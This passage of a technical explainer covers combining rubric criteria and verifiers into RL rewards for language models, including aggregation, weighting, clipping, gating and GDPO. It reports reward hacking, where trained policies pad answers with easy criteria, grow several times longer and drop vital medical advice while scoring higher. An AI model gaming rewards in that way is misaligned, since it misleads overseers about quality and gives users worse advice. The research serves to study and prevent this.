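| HealthBench Professional | 68.30 | 64.07 |
| HealthBench Professional, adjusted for length | 44.57 | 53.45 |
| Positive criteria met in training | 89.6% | 72.9% |

Explicit aggregation led to answers about twice as long. NAVER suggests that a sum keeps rising with each further criterion an answer covers, while an overall rating may stop rising once the answer is good enough. HealthBench also adds up criteria, so its unadjusted score favours a policy trained to maximize such a sum. NAVER ran most of its configurations only once, but chance is unlikely to explain a 28-point gap on the length-adjusted Hard test. The company chose implicit aggregation for its model.

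There are also theoretical arguments for explicit aggregation. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, point out that separate verdicts give partial credit and average out random errors. The six positive criteria in the bicarbonate rubric allow 21 different totals, which reduces ties. If the judge's errors on the criteria are independent and equally large, the variance of the error in the reward is the variance for one criterion divided by

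M = (Σ wₖ)² / Σ wₖ²

For those six criteria M is 22²/88, or 5.5, which reduces the typical error by more than half. Errors that the judge makes on several criteria at once do not average out this way.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues informally that when a judge compares two answers on a whole rubric of K equally weighted criteria, the result carries roughly 1/K² as much information about any one criterion as a comparison on that criterion alone. For ten criteria, that is about a hundredth.

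Both arguments concern how precisely the judge measures an answer. Neither covers how the policy changes its answers to raise the total, which was the problem with explicit aggregation at NAVER. On present evidence, implicit aggregation is safer where long answers are a problem.

The weights seem to matter less than the criteria. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels from their rubrics, the policy scored 38.8 per cent on HealthBench, compared with 37.2 per cent with the labels. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9 per cent. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) held the criteria and verdicts fixed and found that neither changing the weights nor arranging the criteria in a hierarchy consistently improved evaluation.

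### Where the criteria come from

Experts can write the criteria. According to Ahmadi and colleagues, 262 physicians from 26 specialties wrote the rubrics for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations. Because few developers can pay experts to cover a whole training set, many ask a strong model to write the rubrics instead.

Gunjal and colleagues tested how much a model-written rubric depends on having a good answer to work from. They trained policies on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others. All the rubric rewards in this experiment used implicit aggregation.

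| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating with no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics written by the model without a reference answer trained a policy that scored 32.0 per cent, compared with 35.9 per cent when the model had the reference. The lower score is hardly better than the result of having the judge compare each rollout directly with the reference. With a reference, the model's rubrics did about as well as human ones. Using a stronger model to write the rubrics recovered part of the loss. Across six models writing without references, scores ranged from 31.1 to 34.2 per cent, and GPT-4o's rubrics produced the highest. The reference answer apparently supplies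 medical facts that the model would otherwise leave out or get wrong.

A rubric written before training can't cover everything the policy will try. Rezaei and colleagues give the example of a question about testing for carbon dioxide, whose rubric awards 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer can add irrelevant chemistry and still get full marks, and it earns nothing extra for adding a useful fact.

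Online Rubrics Elicitation adds criteria to the rubric during training. At each step, the current policy and a comparison model each answer the prompt eight times. The comparison model is either the original policy or the policy from the previous step. Another model, o3-mini, reads the answers in pairs, one from each model, and turns any useful difference that the rubric misses into a new weighted criterion. After removing duplicates, the method adds about eight criteria, and the judge grades the rollouts with the expanded rubric. The researchers prove a limit on how much missing criteria can distort the policy's update. The limit is proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria, so it falls with each important criterion the method finds.

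Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on general questions and on expert questions in science and mathematics. The table gives the policies' scores against human-written rubrics on held-out questions. The online method here compared the policy with its previous version.

| Rubrics used in training | General questions | Expert questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written | 58.8 | 37.1 |
| Human-written | 61.0 | 39.2 |
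| Human-written, plus criteria added online | 63.2 | 41.5 |

AlpacaEval uses a judge to compare a model's answers with those of a fixed model. The added criteria raised the win rate from 46.4 to 55.0 per cent, but only from 28.0 to 30.4 per cent after a correction for length, so longer answers account for much of the apparent improvement.

NAVER also wrote new rubrics during the last stage of training its medical specialist model. For each prompt, a model read the policy's current rollouts alongside reference answers from four other models, then wrote criteria for that group. This stage added 3.07 points on HealthBench Hard, while the earlier stage, which used fixed rubrics, added 12.47. The figures don't show which kind of rubric is better, because the stages differed in length and starting point and the scores aren't adjusted for response length.

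### Fitting the weights to examples

Instead of choosing weights by hand, a developer can fit them to examples of good and bad answers. An early case came from OpenAI. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, wanted a model to refuse harmful requests politely without refusing harmless ones. They broke the desired behaviour into short statements about an answer, for example that it contains an apology or that it criticizes the user. A grading model gave the probability that each statement was true. The total reward was

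R = R₀ + Σ wᵢφᵢ

where R₀ is the score from a conventional reward model trained for helpfulness. Each φᵢ is the probability of one statement, or of a combination of statements such as those that make up an ideal refusal. There were between 18 and 23 of these features, depending on whether the model should comply, refuse outright or decline with care.

To fit the weights, the team generated four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a harmful request, these might be a perfect refusal, two clumsy refusals and an answer containing the forbidden material. The written policy determined their correct order, so nobody had to rank them. For every pair in which answer a should beat answer b, the fitting procedure reduced the loss

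max(0, 1 + R_b − R_a)

which is zero once a leads by at least 1. If a perfect refusal has a total reward of 2.0 and a judgmental one 1.5, the loss is 0.5, and the procedure adjusts the weights to widen the gap. With so few weights, this took a couple of minutes on a laptop.

Human evaluators found that the model trained with the fitted rules avoided unsafe content in 97.3 per cent of cases and needless refusals in 97.0 per cent. For a model trained on human safety data, the figures were 100 and 84.7 per cent. The F1 score, which combines the two figures, was 97.1 for the fitted rules, 91.7 for the human safety data and 95.8 for a model trained only to be helpful. The fitted rules therefore improved F1 by 5.4 points over the human safety data, but by only 1.3 points over the model trained only to be helpful.

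Mu and colleagues also tried setting the weights by hand, with 1 for an ideal answer, −1 for forbidden content and fractions in between. These weights generally led to more needless refusals than the fitted ones, though they could also make the model safer. Besides estimating how important each statement is, fitting adjusts for how strongly the grader's probabilities respond to it, which a developer choosing weights by hand can't easily see.

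### Why equal weights don't give equal influence

A judge may give scores far apart on one criterion and close together on another. The first then has more influence on the total, even if both have the same weight. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, measure this with the *reward gain* of a criterion:

Δₖ = average score when criterion k is met − average score when it is not

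Their scores are log-odds. In the following example, answer A meets the first two criteria and answer B meets only the third. The judge gets all six verdicts right, giving positive scores to criteria that are met and negative scores to the others.

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 5 | 6 | −9 | 0.67 |
| Answer B | −4 | −3 | 18 | 3.67 |
| Reward gain | 9 | 9 | 27 | 15 |

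Answer A meets more criteria, but B gets the higher reward because the judge is so much more emphatic about the third criterion.

Converting the scores to yes or no doesn't remove the problem when the judge makes mistakes. The reward gain from meeting a criterion is then the share of good answers the judge accepts on that criterion minus the share of bad answers it accepts. A criterion the judge often gets wrong therefore has a smaller gain and less influence.

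Fan and colleagues split the reward difference between two answers into three parts. They first write the score of answer i on criterion k as

Dᵢₖ = aₖ + ΔₖYᵢₖ + εᵢₖ

Here Yᵢₖ is 1 if the answer truly meets the criterion and 0 if not, aₖ is the average score of answers that do not meet it, and εᵢₖ is whatever remains. The reward is the average of these scores over K criteria. When one answer's reward is subtracted from another's, aₖ cancels. Writing each gain as the average gain Δ̄ plus its distance from that average then gives

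Rᵢ − Rⱼ = B + G + E

B = Δ̄(Sᵢ − Sⱼ) / K

G = (1/K) Σ (Δₖ − Δ̄)(Yᵢₖ − Yⱼₖ)

E = (1/K) Σ (εᵢₖ − εⱼₖ)

where Sᵢ is the number of criteria that answer i meets. B is the difference that would remain if every criterion had the same gain, and it always favours the answer that meets more criteria, provided the average gain is positive. G is the effect of unequal gains. It helps when the better answer meets the criteria with large gains and hurts when the worse answer does. E is the effect of the judge's other variation.

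In the example, B is 15 × 1/3 = 5. G is (−6 − 6 − 12)/3 = −8, and E is 0 because each average comes from a single answer. The total is −3, which matches 0.67 − 3.67.

The researchers measured these effects on PointRubric, a dataset that records whether each answer truly meets each criterion. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the rewards ordered 99.00 per cent of pairs correctly when G was positive and 86.44 per cent when it was negative.

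Fan and colleagues tried to correct the unequal gains by rescaling every criterion to the same gain, but the ranking got worse. They did the rescaling with the true labels, which a developer wouldn't normally have. The share of groups with every pair in the right order fell from 75.30 to 70.26 per cent. With the larger Qwen3.6-27B as the judge, it fell from 84.89 to 79.14 per cent.

Dividing each criterion's scores by its gain, the number of points by which the judge scores good answers above bad ones, removes differences in gain between criteria but can amplify noise. A random deviation of 3 points is one ninth of a gain of 27 but one third of a gain of 9. The rescaling therefore gives more influence to noise on the criteria where the judge separates good answers from bad ones least clearly.

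### Clipping the extreme scores

Other developers normalize each reward separately before combining them. Fan and colleagues instead propose limiting extreme scores with Dual-Center Clipping, a method that needs no labels. It pools the scores on all criteria for every rollout in a group, sorts them, and tries each way of splitting the list into a low part and a high part. It keeps the split with the smallest total distance between the scores and the median of their own part. The two medians become the limits. The method replaces any score outside them with the nearest limit, then averages the scores as before.

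The six scores in the example, from lowest to highest, are −9, −4, −3, 5, 6 and 18. The best division is between −3 and 5, which gives medians of −4 and 6. Clipping changes answer A's −9 to −4 and answer B's 18 to 6. A's average rises from 0.67 to 2.33 and B's falls from 3.67 to −0.33, so A now correctly ranks above B.

Clipping raised the share of fully correct groups on PointRubric from 75.30 to 77.22 per cent with Mistral-7B and from 84.89 to 85.37 per cent with Qwen3.6-27B. Qwen3.6-27B gained more on RubricHub-6, from 36.99 to 42.12 per cent, although a model rather than people supplied those labels. Most of the benefit comes from the upper limit. Of 1,964 groups, clipping only the high scores ranked 1,004 correctly, compared with 1,007 for clipping at both ends.

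Importance weights were less reliable. The weights supplied with PointRubric lowered the share of fully correct groups in four of ten comparisons and left it unchanged in two. Weights learned with the same kind of loss that Mu and colleagues used raised that share in nine of the ten, but learning them requires labelled data.

The team then trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with GRPO, using clipped scores as the reward. Each writing prompt had 31 or 32 criteria, and Qwen3.6-27B judged eight sampled answers per prompt. WritingBench's own grading model scored the trained policies, and their scores are averages over three runs.

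| Training reward | WritingBench score |
|---|---|
| No training | 43.32 |
| Average log-odds | 45.83 |
| Average probability | 48.53 |
| Average clipped log-odds | 52.24 |

Clipping the log-odds raised the score by 6.41 points, and scores varied by less than half a point between runs. Clipped log-odds also scored 3.71 points higher than probabilities, which is a more useful comparison for most developers because probabilities already limit each criterion's influence. Fan and colleagues explain that probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, while the clipping limits adapt to each group and leave about half of the scores unchanged. They did not train a policy on plain yes-or-no verdicts, the most common form of rubric reward, and they tested only one policy on one kind of task.

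## What if a good mark on one criterion makes up for failing another?

A weighted sum lets an answer make up for failing one criterion by meeting others. In the bicarbonate example, an answer recommending five times the right dose still earned nearly a third of the marks. The problem grows with the number of easy criteria. Suppose a rubric on chest pain gives 5 points for telling the patient to call an ambulance, which is vital, and 1 point for each of ten easy criteria, such as mentioning rest. An answer that meets only the ten easy criteria earns 10/15, or 0.67. An answer that tells the patient to call an ambulance and meets three easy criteria earns 8/15, or 0.53. If these are the only two rollouts in the group, GRPO gives the answer that omits the ambulance an advantage of 1 and the other −1.

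The same thing happens on average over many answers. If the policy meets criterion i with probability pᵢ and all the weights are positive, its expected reward is

E[R] = Σ wᵢpᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Raising pᵢ by a given amount adds the same reward however hard the criterion is. Suppose the policy meets each easy criterion half the time and the vital one 30 per cent of the time. Raising all ten easy criteria to 95 per cent adds 10 × 0.45/15, or 0.30, and mostly takes longer answers. Raising the vital criterion to 50 per cent adds 5 × 0.2/15, or 0.07, and may take clinical reasoning the policy doesn't have.

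### Higher scores, worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured the effect in medical advice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 300 steps, using a weighted sum of a judge's verdicts as the reward. A different judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then scored the model on two measures. *Coverage* is its score on HealthBench's criteria for each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. *Appropriateness* is its score on a separate set of physician-written criteria that the researchers kept out of training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

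Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. With the larger Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. When the team repeated the 4B runs and tested them during training, most of the drop in appropriateness came in the first 50 steps, from 55.8 to 35.9.

After training, the policy's answers were about four times as long. When one user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case. One criterion is to avoid wordy referrals that could distract the user from seeking care.

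DeepSeek-V4-Pro's verdicts agreed with physicians' almost as well as physicians agreed with each other, with a score of 0.62 compared with 0.65. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna also compared pairs of answers without seeing any rubric. Excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 66 per cent of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 94 per cent.

### Is the weighted sum to blame?

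The researchers changed one part of the training at a time to find the cause.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, strong penalty for drift | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
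| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Halving the length limit made answers 42 per cent shorter but hardly improved appropriateness. A strong KL penalty, which discourages the policy from drifting from the original model, restored most of the lost appropriateness. It did so mainly by preventing the policy from learning, since coverage and answer length also stayed close to their starting values. Weaker penalties left appropriateness below 28.

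Changing the evaluating judge didn't remove the effect either. GPT-5.6-luna ranked the trained models in nearly the same order as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But with a judge from the same family as the training judge, the measured drop in appropriateness was only 8.2 points instead of 28.1, so a developer who tests a policy with such a judge could miss most of the decline.

To check the data, the team trained the same model to imitate example answers from the rubric dataset, without reinforcement learning. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, and the model matched the best rubric-trained policy on HealthBench. Imitation also raised scores on most tests outside medicine, although the 8B model lost 12 points on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond.

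Appropriateness rose while the policy kept learning only when the method of combining verdicts was changed. These changes recovered between a third and two fifths of the loss in appropriateness without rewording any criterion. The rest of the loss needs another explanation, and some researchers attribute it to gaps in the rubrics.

### Grouping criteria that must hold together

The team's remedy, ProRubric, has a model sort each rubric into two to five groups before training. In medicine these follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies, planning tests and deciding what the patient should do next. An answer gets credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it:

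Gₖ = Π qᵢ

R = Σ WₖGₖ / Σ Wₖ

Here qᵢ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion i and 0 if not, the product runs over the criteria in group k, and Wₖ is the sum of their weights, ignoring minus signs.

In the chest pain example, the ambulance criterion and three easy criteria could form a group worth 8 points, and the other seven easy criteria a group worth 7. The answer that omits the ambulance now earns 7/15, or 0.47. The answer that meets the ambulance criterion and the three grouped with it still earns 0.53, so it ranks first.

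Grouping also changes what the policy gains by improving on one criterion. If it meets the criteria independently of each other, the gain per unit of probability is

∂E[R]/∂pᵢ = (Wₖ / Σ W) Π pⱼ

where the product runs over the other criteria in the same group. Suppose the policy meets the three easy criteria 90 per cent of the time and calls for an ambulance 10 per cent of the time. The gain for the ambulance criterion is 8/15 × 0.9³, or 0.39, and the gain for each easy criterion in its group is 8/15 × 0.1 × 0.9², or 0.04. Under the weighted sum the gains were 0.33 and 0.07. The easy criteria are worth little until the policy learns to call for the ambulance.

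In practice, a model rewrites each group as a short description, and the judge gives one verdict on whether the answer meets it, rather than multiplying separate verdicts. The description ends with a *failure clause*, which names a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that makes the answer fail the group whatever else it contains.

The group scores are still added together, so doing well on one group can make up for failing another. For a question about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric turned 32 criteria into four groups, with weights of 59 for recognizing an emergency, 118 for possible causes, 36 for tests and 20 for clear communication. An answer that fails the emergency group but passes the other three still earns 174 of 233 points, or 0.75.

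The researchers tested what each reward encourages before training any policy. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded the change in reward on a 100-point scale.

| Edit | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |
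| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.0 |

With the weighted sum, an answer could lose its key advice, gain one superficial mention and score higher than before. ProRubric reduced the gain from naming an item and penalized needless tests. But deleting the key advice still lowered the score by only 2.2 points, a weak penalty for the most serious fault in the table.

Training with ProRubric gave an appropriateness score of 36.8, which is 10.8 points higher than the weighted sum but still far below the untrained model's 54.1. Coverage was 35.0. Answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training. The researchers attribute the remaining gap to the reward that extra material still earns across groups. Judges without a rubric gave opposite results. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the ProRubric-trained model over the untrained one in 67 per cent of decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model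 in 80 per cent.

One overall rating on the original rubric gave almost the same result as ProRubric, 36.7 for appropriateness and 34.9 for coverage. This agrees with NAVER's experience with its medical model, so in medicine a developer can get the benefit without regrouping criteria. Adding a criterion for staying in scope and suiting the user raised ProRubric to 43.1 and the overall rating to 44.1. The team doesn't count this as part of its method because the new criterion covers nearly the same things as the held-out criteria.

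### Science, dialogue and writing

To compare subjects, the researchers scored 200 answers from each subject on four general criteria, such as whether the answer deals with the main request first and whether it avoids repetition. The table shows the change from the untrained model.

| Subject | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
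| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

The science rubrics ask for substantial work, such as deriving a threshold energy, so answers rarely earned credit for merely naming an item. They still earned credit for correct but unrequested material, and they grew repetitive. In science, using an overall rating or grouping criteria without rewriting them recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5. The researchers suggest that long lists of demanding criteria overburden the judge.

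Whether the science answers became worse depends on how much a reader values completeness. When the judges compared whole answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost always chose the policy trained on the weighted sum, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model in 90 per cent of decided pairs. In dialogue, both judges tended to choose the trained policy despite its lower score. The researchers have no firm explanation for the improvement in writing.

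ProRubric does worse than the weighted sum where breadth is the goal. On ResearchQA, which tests how fully an answer covers the scientific literature, it scored 61.1 against 62.9. But its average over seven benchmarks was higher, at 46.9 against 45.6.

### Larger weights or a gate?

A simpler approach is to give the vital criterion more weight, but this may not help. In the chest pain example, any weight above 10 would prevent the easy criteria from outweighing it. However, tripling the weights of critical criteria in the medical experiment brought no benefit. One reason may be that a criterion's influence is its weight multiplied by its reward gain, as Fan and colleagues show. If the judge separates good answers from bad ones only a third as clearly on the vital criterion as on the others, tripling its weight only gives it the influence the original weight was meant to provide.

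The alternative is a *gate*, which withholds the easy reward until the answer passes a threshold on the harder one:

r_easy = r_easy if r_hard ≥ t, and 0 otherwise

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on mathematics. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Fixed rules determined both rewards, so judge errors could not affect the results. The length reward was much easier to earn, and the policy learned to meet the limit first, becoming less accurate as a result.

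Reducing the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers exceeded the limit, but reducing it to 0.25 had a clear effect. GRPO's arithmetic helps explain this. If every answer in a group is wrong, only the length reward varies, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels its weight, so short wrong answers get the same advantage whether the weight is 1 or 0.25. With a gate that gives the length reward only to correct answers, every answer in such a group gets 0 and the policy doesn't change.

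The researchers then gave the length reward only for correct answers. They tried this with GRPO and with their own method, GDPO, which normalizes each reward separately. The table shows results on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

| Training | Correct | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length reward for any answer | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
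| GDPO, length reward for any answer | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The gate improved accuracy on AIME but led to many more overlong answers. With GRPO, it slightly lowered accuracy on three of four other mathematics tests and did not improve it on the fourth. With GDPO, it raised accuracy on two of the four. It also made the weights more useful, because lowering the weight of the gated length reward steadily relaxed the length limit.

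*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a rubric for questions about images that labels each criterion essential or additional and scores it from 0 to 1. A gate sets the whole reward to 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more are only partly met. In the chest pain example, the answer that leaves out the ambulance would get 0. Models trained with the full system scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher across 15 benchmarks than models trained on the final answer alone, but the system also changed how the judge works, so this result doesn't show how much the gate helped.

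A gate can also be based on how individual criteria depend on each other. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) maps these dependencies in a graph and reduces the credit for a criterion when the answer fails a prerequisite. For example, an answer with the wrong bicarbonate dose would earn less for explaining that dose. This method requires a dependency map for every rubric.

### When the judge gives credit for failed work

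A developer who combines a judge with a fixed check can create the same problem by accident. In *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write small software tools. Each tool had a Python function and a description of how other models should call it. If the description named a function that didn't exist in the code, the fixed check gave 0, but the judge's rules only halved the tool's score.

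Suppose the judge still gives a broken tool 0.4 and the judge's score has a weight of 0.5, so the tool gets a reward of 0.2. If most tools in its group get 0, its advantage is positive and the policy learns to write more tools like it.

In an early run, the share of tools that failed the fixed check jumped from 2.6 to 23.9 per cent in one step and reached 28.6 per cent in the next. Tam and colleagues attributed the rise to the mismatch between the check and the judge, and changed the judge's score for a missing function to 0. They also recommend ignoring the judge whenever the fixed check gives 0.

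Their diagnosis is uncertain. In that run, tools that failed the check never reached the judge, so it could not have given them partial credit. The researchers suggest that the judge had rewarded a style with many helper functions, which later led the policy to mismatch the names. They also don't report a run that tests the correction on its own. The arithmetic is still a good reason to gate the judge, but if every tool in a group fails the check, the policy no longer gets scores from the judge that separate near misses from hopeless attempts.

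### A soft "and"

A gate needs a threshold, and a small change in the score can switch the reward on or off. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, proposed a smoother way to require several qualities at once. They worked with conventional reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and combined them as

u = Σ log σ(rᵢ − rᵢ*)

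where rᵢ is the answer's score for quality i, rᵢ* is the score of a reference answer that is good enough, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). Each σ term is the probability that people would prefer the answer to the reference on that quality. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so if the judgements are independent, u is the log of the probability that the answer is good in every respect.

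Suppose answer A has a 0.9 probability of being good on each of two qualities, and answer B has 0.45 on one and 0.99 on the other. The log-odds add up to 4.39 for both answers, so summing those scores ranks them equally. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.81 for A and 0.45 for B, which makes A about 1.8 times as likely to be good on both qualities.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO and compared this sum with the best of nine weighted sums. The transformed rewards produced more answers that improved on the original model in both helpfulness and harmlessness, however far training had moved the policy. The transformed rewards also level off once an answer is clearly better than the reference, which reduced reward hacking.

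How well the method works depends on the reference. If the reference is too weak, the reward levels off before the policy has learned much. If it is too strong, most answers fall well below it, where log σ(x) is close to x, so the method becomes a plain sum again.

The same limitation applies to a judge that gives only yes-or-no verdicts. If every "yes" counts as 0.95 and every "no" as 0.05, each additional "yes" raises u by the same amount, so GRPO computes the same advantages as it would from the number of criteria met. The soft "and" therefore needs graded probabilities, and they have to be reasonably accurate, because one mistaken probability near 0 can outweigh all the others. The soft "and" also treats every quality as necessary, so it suits a few essential requirements better than a long rubric of minor ones.

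### The cost of stricter rewards

Requiring an answer to meet several criteria at once makes rewards rarer, especially early in training. Suppose a policy meets each of ten criteria 70 per cent of the time, independently. Only 2.8 per cent of its answers meet all ten, and about 80 per cent of groups of eight answers contain none that do. With an all-or-nothing reward, the policy learns nothing from those groups. Once it meets each criterion 90 per cent of the time, only about 3 per cent of groups lack an answer that meets all ten.

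*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) measured this in a search task. With a reward of 1 for finding the right result and 0 otherwise, rewards differed within only 6.5 per cent of response groups. In the medical experiment, merging the whole rubric into a single ProRubric group gave identical rewards within about two thirds of response groups. The resulting policy scored 36.9 for appropriateness, the same as with several ProRubric groups, but coverage fell from 35.0 to 33.5.

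All-or-nothing rewards can still train better policies than partial credit. *AdvancedIF* (2025) trained a model to follow detailed instructions. The model scored 58.1 with an all-or-nothing reward, 53.6 with partial credit and 55.7 with an equal mix of the two. The benchmark also emphasizes meeting every instruction, which favours the all-or-nothing reward. In *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* (2026), models learned to put passages of a document back in order. Rewarding only a perfect order worked about as well as partial credit for a Llama model but much worse for a Qwen model.

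Requiring an answer to meet every criterion also compounds the judge's false negatives. If a judge wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the criteria an answer meets, and its errors are independent, an all-or-nothing reward on ten criteria rejects 40 per cent of perfect answers. A gate on the one vital criterion rejects only 5 per cent of them. The gate also leaves more groups to learn from. Even if the policy meets that criterion only 10 per cent of the time, 57 per cent of groups of eight answers contain at least one that passes.

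## Should the verifiers stay separate reward functions or be merged first?

A developer often has several verifiers for the same answer. A program written by the policy might get one score from a test suite, another from a judge that rates its readability, and a third from a rule that limits its length. GRPO needs one advantage for each rollout, so the developer has to combine these scores at some point. The usual method adds them into one reward and compares the totals within each group of rollouts. GDPO, which Liu and colleagues proposed, compares the rollouts on each reward separately and then adds the resulting advantages.

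### Two orders of the same steps

Let rᵢₖ be the score of rollout i on reward k, and wₖ the weight of that reward. Within the group, reward k has an average μₖ and a standard deviation σₖ. Merging first gives

Rᵢ = Σ wₖrᵢₖ

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ_R) / σ_R

where μ_R and σ_R are the average and standard deviation of the totals. Separate normalization gives

Aᵢ = Σ wₖ(rᵢₖ − μₖ) / σₖ

A reward that is the same for every rollout adds nothing to this sum.

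GDPO then divides the advantages of all rollouts in a training batch, which covers many prompts, by their common standard deviation. This stops the updates from growing as the developer adds rewards, and it leaves the order of the rollouts unchanged. Liu and colleagues found that training sometimes failed to converge without this step. *C-MORAL* (2026), which trained language models to modify molecules, also found it important for stable training.

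The two procedures differ only because they divide by different spreads. The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so μ_R = Σ wₖμₖ and

Rᵢ − μ_R = Σ wₖ(rᵢₖ − μₖ)

The left side is the merged advantage before division, and the right side is the separate advantage before division. They are equal for any weights and any number of rollouts. With the division included, the two advantages are

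merged: Aᵢ = Σ (wₖ/σ_R)(rᵢₖ − μₖ)

separate: Aᵢ = Σ (wₖ/σₖ)(rᵢₖ − μₖ)

Merging divides every reward by the same number, so the rewards keep the relative weights the developer chose. Separate normalization replaces each weight wₖ with wₖ/σₖ, which changes from group to group. If a judge rates answers from 0 to 100 and the tests give a score from 0 to 1, separate normalization keeps the judge's ratings from far outweighing the test results. It can also reverse the order of two rollouts, which merging can't do.

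### What the difference does in small groups

Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two pass-or-fail rewards and two rollouts. In one group, the first rollout fails on both rewards and the second passes on one, so the totals are 0 and 1. In another, the second rollout passes on both, so the totals are 0 and 2. Merging gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 in both groups. Separate normalization gives the same figures in the first group, but −1.41 and 1.41 in the second, because the better rollout earns 0.71 on each reward. (These figures, and those in the examples below, use the convention that divides the squared deviations by G − 1.)

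Merging can also remove the learning signal entirely. In the next group, every rollout earns exactly one of three rewards. The figures in brackets are the normalized scores.

| Rollout | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward 3 | Total | Separate advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 (0.87) | 0 (−0.50) | 0 (−0.50) | 1 | −0.13 |
| B | 1 (0.87) | 0 (−0.50) | 0 (−0.50) | 1 | −0.13 |
| C | 0 (−0.87) | 1 (1.50) | 0 (−0.50) | 1 | 0.13 |
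| D | 0 (−0.87) | 0 (−0.50) | 1 (1.50) | 1 | 0.13 |

The totals are all equal, so the merged advantages are all 0. Separate normalization favours C and D because each earned a reward that no other rollout earned. If a share p of the group passes on a reward, a pass raises the advantage in proportion to √((1 − p)/p), and a failure lowers it in proportion to √(p/(1 − p)). A pass or failure therefore changes the advantage more when it is rarer.

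Another of the paper's examples does not work as described. With three rollouts and rewards of (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the totals are again all 1. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO would produce non-zero advantages, but the normalized scores are (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15), which cancel when weighted equally. The same happens in every group where two equally weighted pass-or-fail rewards give identical totals, because the rewards are then either constant or exact opposites. With only two such rewards, separate normalization can therefore change the advantages only in groups whose totals already differ.

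### How GDPO performed

Liu and colleagues compared the two procedures on three kinds of task. All the rewards came from fixed rules, so the results are not direct evidence about judges.

For tool calling, they trained two small Qwen2.5 models for 100 steps on 4,000 examples, with four rollouts per question. One reward scored the format as 0 or 1, and the other scored the model's calls against the correct ones on a scale from −3 to 3. The table gives the 1.5-billion-parameter model's averages over five runs on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use.

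| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| Merged | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| Merged, without dividing by the spread | 29.3% | 0% |
| Separate | 32.8% | 80.7% |

With the 3-billion-parameter model, separate normalization raised accuracy from 39.2 to 40.9 per cent and correct formatting from 81.6 to 82.2 per cent.

The run without division is informative because the two procedures are identical up to that step. In that run, the model learned to choose the right calls but never learned the format. This is probably because the correctness reward could vary by 6 points and the format reward by only 1. Without the division, a difference in format reward stays small even when all four answers in a group are equally correct.

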